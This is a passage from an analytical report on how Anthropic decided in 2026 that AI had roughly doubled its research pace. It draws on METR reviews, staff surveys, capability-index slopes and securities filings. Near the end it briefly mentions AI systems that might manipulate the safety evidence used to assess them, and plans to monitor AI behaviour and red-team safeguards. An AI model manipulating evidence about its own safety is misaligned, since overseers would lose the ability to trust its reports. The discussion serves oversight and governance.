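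Respondents to METR's own survey may also have overstated their gains from AI. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and that they expected 2.5-fold in March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the gap between perceived and real gains. METR also found early signs that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

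Outsiders' estimates are not clearly more accurate than those of staff. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, Greenblatt's best guess for the true speed-up was 1.55. His formula converts that into a pace multiple of about 1.2, whereas a fourfold gain would give 1.75. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. METR's November estimate of a roughly doubled pace, attributed mostly to AI, suggests that his forecast was too low.

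Controlled trials, the obvious remedy, have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Developers who benefit most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the trial likely understated the speed-up. Lower pay also changed who took part, and METR could not reliably measure how much time developers spent when they ran several AI agents at once.

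METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which is a program for further training a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task compared with using no AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as without AI. But someone would still have to measure the speed-up from Opus 4.6. A script's running time is also far easier to improve and check than most research.

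### What the method can establish

On the assumptions in the table, doubling the pace of progress requires a speed-up of 3.7 even in the most favourable case, and diminishing returns can only raise that figure. A company with good evidence that its researchers are less than three times as fast as before can therefore be fairly confident that automated research has not doubled its pace. Confirming a doubling is much harder, because the least favourable case in the table requires a speed-up of 39, and diminishing returns could raise that further.

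Anthropic's latest figures fall between those limits. Cotra reports that staff informally put the speed-up from internal models at about 12, which she notes is close to her own estimate of 10. The agreement is weak confirmation, since her estimate could easily have been half or twice as large. Depending on the assumptions in the table, a speed-up of 12 corresponds to a pace multiple of about 1.5 to 4, before accounting for diminishing returns.

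The method can also test whether a measured acceleration is consistent with its supposed cause. Lifland and colleagues read METR's result as a pace multiple of 1.7 due to AI, which they stress is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. A pace multiple of 1.7 requires a speed-up of about 3.7 on Greenblatt's assumptions, or about 5.8 with even splits at both steps. If a careful trial at Anthropic found a speed-up of only 2, either METR's measured pace would be too high or something besides faster researchers would have to explain much of the acceleration.

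Better surveys would make these checks more useful. Greenblatt recommends publishing the exact question and how long people spent on it, and having an outside group question employees who understand the different kinds of speed-up. Repeating the same question would also help show how the speed-up changes. If staff always overstate their speed-up by 50%, the ratio between one survey's result and the next is still accurate, although the pace multiple calculated from any single survey is too high.

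In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend combining staff surveys with other measures, such as how researchers divide their time and companies their computing power, because no single measure is reliable enough. They also suggest using surveys to compare safety research with capabilities research. If capabilities researchers reported a speed-up of 10 and safety researchers a speed-up of 3, the company would have reason to worry about its defences even if both groups were exaggerating.

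## Deciding whether the threshold is met

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". In November, it told investors that it had met its threshold. The measured pace of progress can't explain the change by itself. In April, when Anthropic's index gave a pace multiple between 1.86 and 4.3, the company decided that it had not crossed the threshold. It decided in November that it had, although METR's main estimate from the same index, 1.9, was within that range. The decision depended on what had caused the acceleration, whether expected progress counted, and whether the threshold applied to one model or the company's whole research effort.

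### February: a conclusion the evidence did not support

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of its policy, focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic wrote that the model performed long software tasks to a high standard but was "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. The company also hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability because its existing tests were becoming too easy.

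In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It objected to the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. It also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked large accelerations short of full automation, which can be enough to cross the threshold.

Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have rejected its conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release: METR's own tests, and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR also updated its review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated version, still found the evidence inadequate. Evidence from months of public use is reassuring, but a company judging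 a new model can't wait for it.

### April: why a steeper slope was not enough

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared slopes on its capability index for the first time. It placed the break at each of the three preceding models, which produced the range of 1.86 to 4.3. The latest break leaves only two scores in the recent period, so a single strong model can largely determine the result. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, scored only about one point above the old trend line.

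Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the pace. It had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and found that they had made those gains without much help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to back up publicly, because the details would reveal its research.

The company also estimated that AI had sped up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, even with the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported. Redwood Research calculated a factor of 1.75 for such a gain, which is only slightly below 2.

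Some staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions in its first weeks. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that the follow-up was biased because it checked only positive claims. This meant it could correct overstated claims but not find contributions that nobody had noticed.

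Anthropic's remaining argument was that the slope reflected the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so if AI had caused the acceleration, it must have been earlier models. This is a good reason to think Mythos Preview wasn't the cause, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was below the threshold. If its earlier models had doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold before Mythos Preview existed.

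Automated tests could no longer determine whether the threshold was met. Mythos Preview passed the score Anthropic had set as equivalent to 40 hours of human work on two of the three tasks that had such a score. Anthropic published these results but did not use them in its decision. It relied mainly on daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The responsible scaling officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to show to outsiders.

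Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. A survey of 18 staff gave some support for this conclusion. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold any.

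In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. But the tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. An on-trend result also doesn't rule out acceleration, because the trend itself may already have become steeper.

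### August: just below 2

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a large majority of the code merged into its production systems. The company believed AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace of that research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a multiple of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

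METR was right about the wording, because the public could not tell from "not yet" that the decision was so close. At a multiple of 1.97, two reference years of progress take a year and about six days, and nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish that from a doubling. If the estimate were as uncertain as METR's later one from the capability index, which had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, there would be about a 46% chance that the true multiple was above 2. Anthropic suspected that its figure was too high, which lowers that chance.

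METR published its review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after Benzinga's article. At double the reference pace, nearly six months' worth of progress would occur in that time. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR regarded the threshold as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

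Anthropic was also cautious because it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, although it thought its models had been "a key factor" in keeping progress fast since then. On that account, if progress would have slowed without AI, then AI accounts for the difference between the current pace and that slower one, but it added little to the fast pace that people had already reached in 2025.

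Mowshowitz reports more figures that Anthropic published in the autumn: an estimate of at least 1.5 in the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and one of about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, the smallest type of Claude. The year's figures don't all measure the same thing, so their apparent rise and fall may be misleading.

| Document | Pace multiple | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
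| Mythos Preview system card, April | 1.86 to 4.3 | Slope of the capability index, whatever the cause |
| Mythos Preview system card, April | Below 2 | Estimated effect of AI on overall progress |
| Public risk report, August | Less than 2 | Acceleration suggested by leading indicators |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2; 1.97 by METR's calculation | The same, with METR's figure taken from one indicator |
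| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | A minimum for the speed-up |
| Haiku system card | About 1.7 | Slope of the capability index |

The minimum of 1.5 is compatible with METR's 1.97, and neither number can be compared directly with the slopes. Anthropic also continued to assess individual models, and in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 it rated the risk from automated research as low because the model remained well below the level of the company's own researchers and engineers.

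### November: from "may imminently" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compared successive versions of its securities filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra argued on 6 November, based on METR's public assessment and the policy's text, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her view is compatible with that of the researchers who leaned towards "no", because they were judging the models of July and she was judging progress up to October.

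The weak point in her reading is that METR's multiple of about 1.9 compares the recent rate with an average past rate, while the policy also requires double the fastest extended rate. If the average was 15 points a year but the fastest three model generations improved at 18, the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times the fastest. Anthropic has not published that fastest rate, so outsiders can't tell whether this objection is correct.

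On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it stated in the next version of the filing that the company had met the threshold. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

### Why the answer changed

The two November statements are consistent because they cover different things. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model, which did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. In the filing, it assessed where its research was heading. A series of models can double the pace of progress even if none of them could do so alone.

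A "dramatic acceleration" refers to a company's progress, but some of the consequences apply to particular models, which the policy calls "highly capable". Anthropic has not specified which future models led it to decide that it had met the threshold, so it's unclear which model will be the first to count as highly capable.

The phrase "observe or expect" mattered most. Suppose a company's pace multiple is 1.7 and rising by 0.05 a month. It will reach 2 in six months, and on the illustrative figures used earlier, the company would need about eight more months to distinguish a doubling from a 1.5-fold acceleration. Because the company can count what it expects, it can act today instead of waiting about fourteen months to confirm the doubling by observation.

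That is a strong argument for including expectations. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in April, when it wrote that its measurement covered the past while the threshold concerned the future. That was a reason to discount a steep slope in April, but by November, considering the future led to the opposite answer.

But the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be or how far ahead it should look. Almost any developer might expect the pace of progress to double eventually. In August, Anthropic put its pace just below 2 and believed AI was helping to sustain it. Version 3.4 had been in force since July, so the company should have asked whether it expected to pass 2 soon. Its forecasts may have justified answering no, but METR could not publish that evidence.

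The requirement about causes also became easier to satisfy. In April, Anthropic could cite interviews in which researchers took credit for the gains. By October, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and even half of that might satisfy the policy.

Rapid spending on compute will make it harder to judge in future whether the threshold is met. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments. If these commitments make training compute grow faster than before, Anthropic will have to separate the effect of the extra compute on AI progress from the effect of automated research.

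### What Anthropic must do now

Most of what the policy calls for at this threshold is not binding.

| Part of the policy | What it calls for | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Progress on the company's plans, with outside review | A commitment; review is compulsory if Anthropic withholds important parts |
| Company plans | Stronger security, records and testing | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
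| Delay | Holding back development and deployment until there is a strong safety case | A commitment only while Anthropic clearly leads its competitors |
| Industry-wide recommendations | Strong arguments that the main routes to catastrophe are closed | Anthropic won't commit to following them alone |

Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on defending itself against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also aims for "eyes on everything", meaning it would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It would systematically test Claude's behaviour, partly by examining the model's internal workings. It wants its own testers to get better at bypassing its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

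The record-keeping plan addresses a danger Anthropic described in its filing. As Claude takes on more of the research, the company might lose track of some processes, and people might find them hard to understand or control.

The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that malicious insiders, including its chief executive, couldn't either. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind such an argument, so reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

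The commitment to delay is unlikely to take effect. It depends on a clear lead, which would be hard to show now that OpenAI has rated one of its own models High for self-improvement.

Outside review is therefore the most concrete consequence. It could matter a great deal, because the private and public versions of the August report differed so much. But the change may be small in practice, because METR had already reviewed the relevant sections of both 2026 risk reports before Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold.

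Anthropic announced little else in the days after its decision. It said it was "evaluating the implications" and still assessing the data, and that it would publish further reports. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy was unchanged on 2 December. Anthropic's October roadmap had already set 15 January 2027 as the date for a framework on the pace of development.

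### Who decides, and who can check

Anthropic's executives have the final word on its risk reports, so the company judges itself. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the whole August report but had not, and he thought it should at least do so next time. The trust also elects a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

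In the same analysis, Mowshowitz read the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and claiming that the company would lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. If so, Anthropic has a deeper conflict of interest, because it is trying to bring about the event that the threshold is meant to warn of.

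Anthropic's incentives are hard to judge because admitting that progress has doubled invites regulation and criticism but may also impress investors. The law also gives companies reasons to disclose known risks to investors, which may be why the decision appeared in a securities filing before any safety document. These incentives don't make the decision wrong, and METR's assessment independently supports it. But METR's evidence concerns progress that had already happened, while Anthropic's decision rests on future models.

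Zinner objected that the public knows the decision but has too little of the forecasting evidence to assess it. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The company says its secrecy is meant to avoid helping competitors. McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, wrote that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

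Anthropic could publish the scores it expects, which would make the decision easier to check without revealing its methods. If the reference rate is 15 points a year, expecting a doubling means expecting the company's best model to gain at least 30 points in the next twelve months. Outsiders could compare that forecast with the actual scores a year later. Publishing the forecast would also commit the company to a reference rate.
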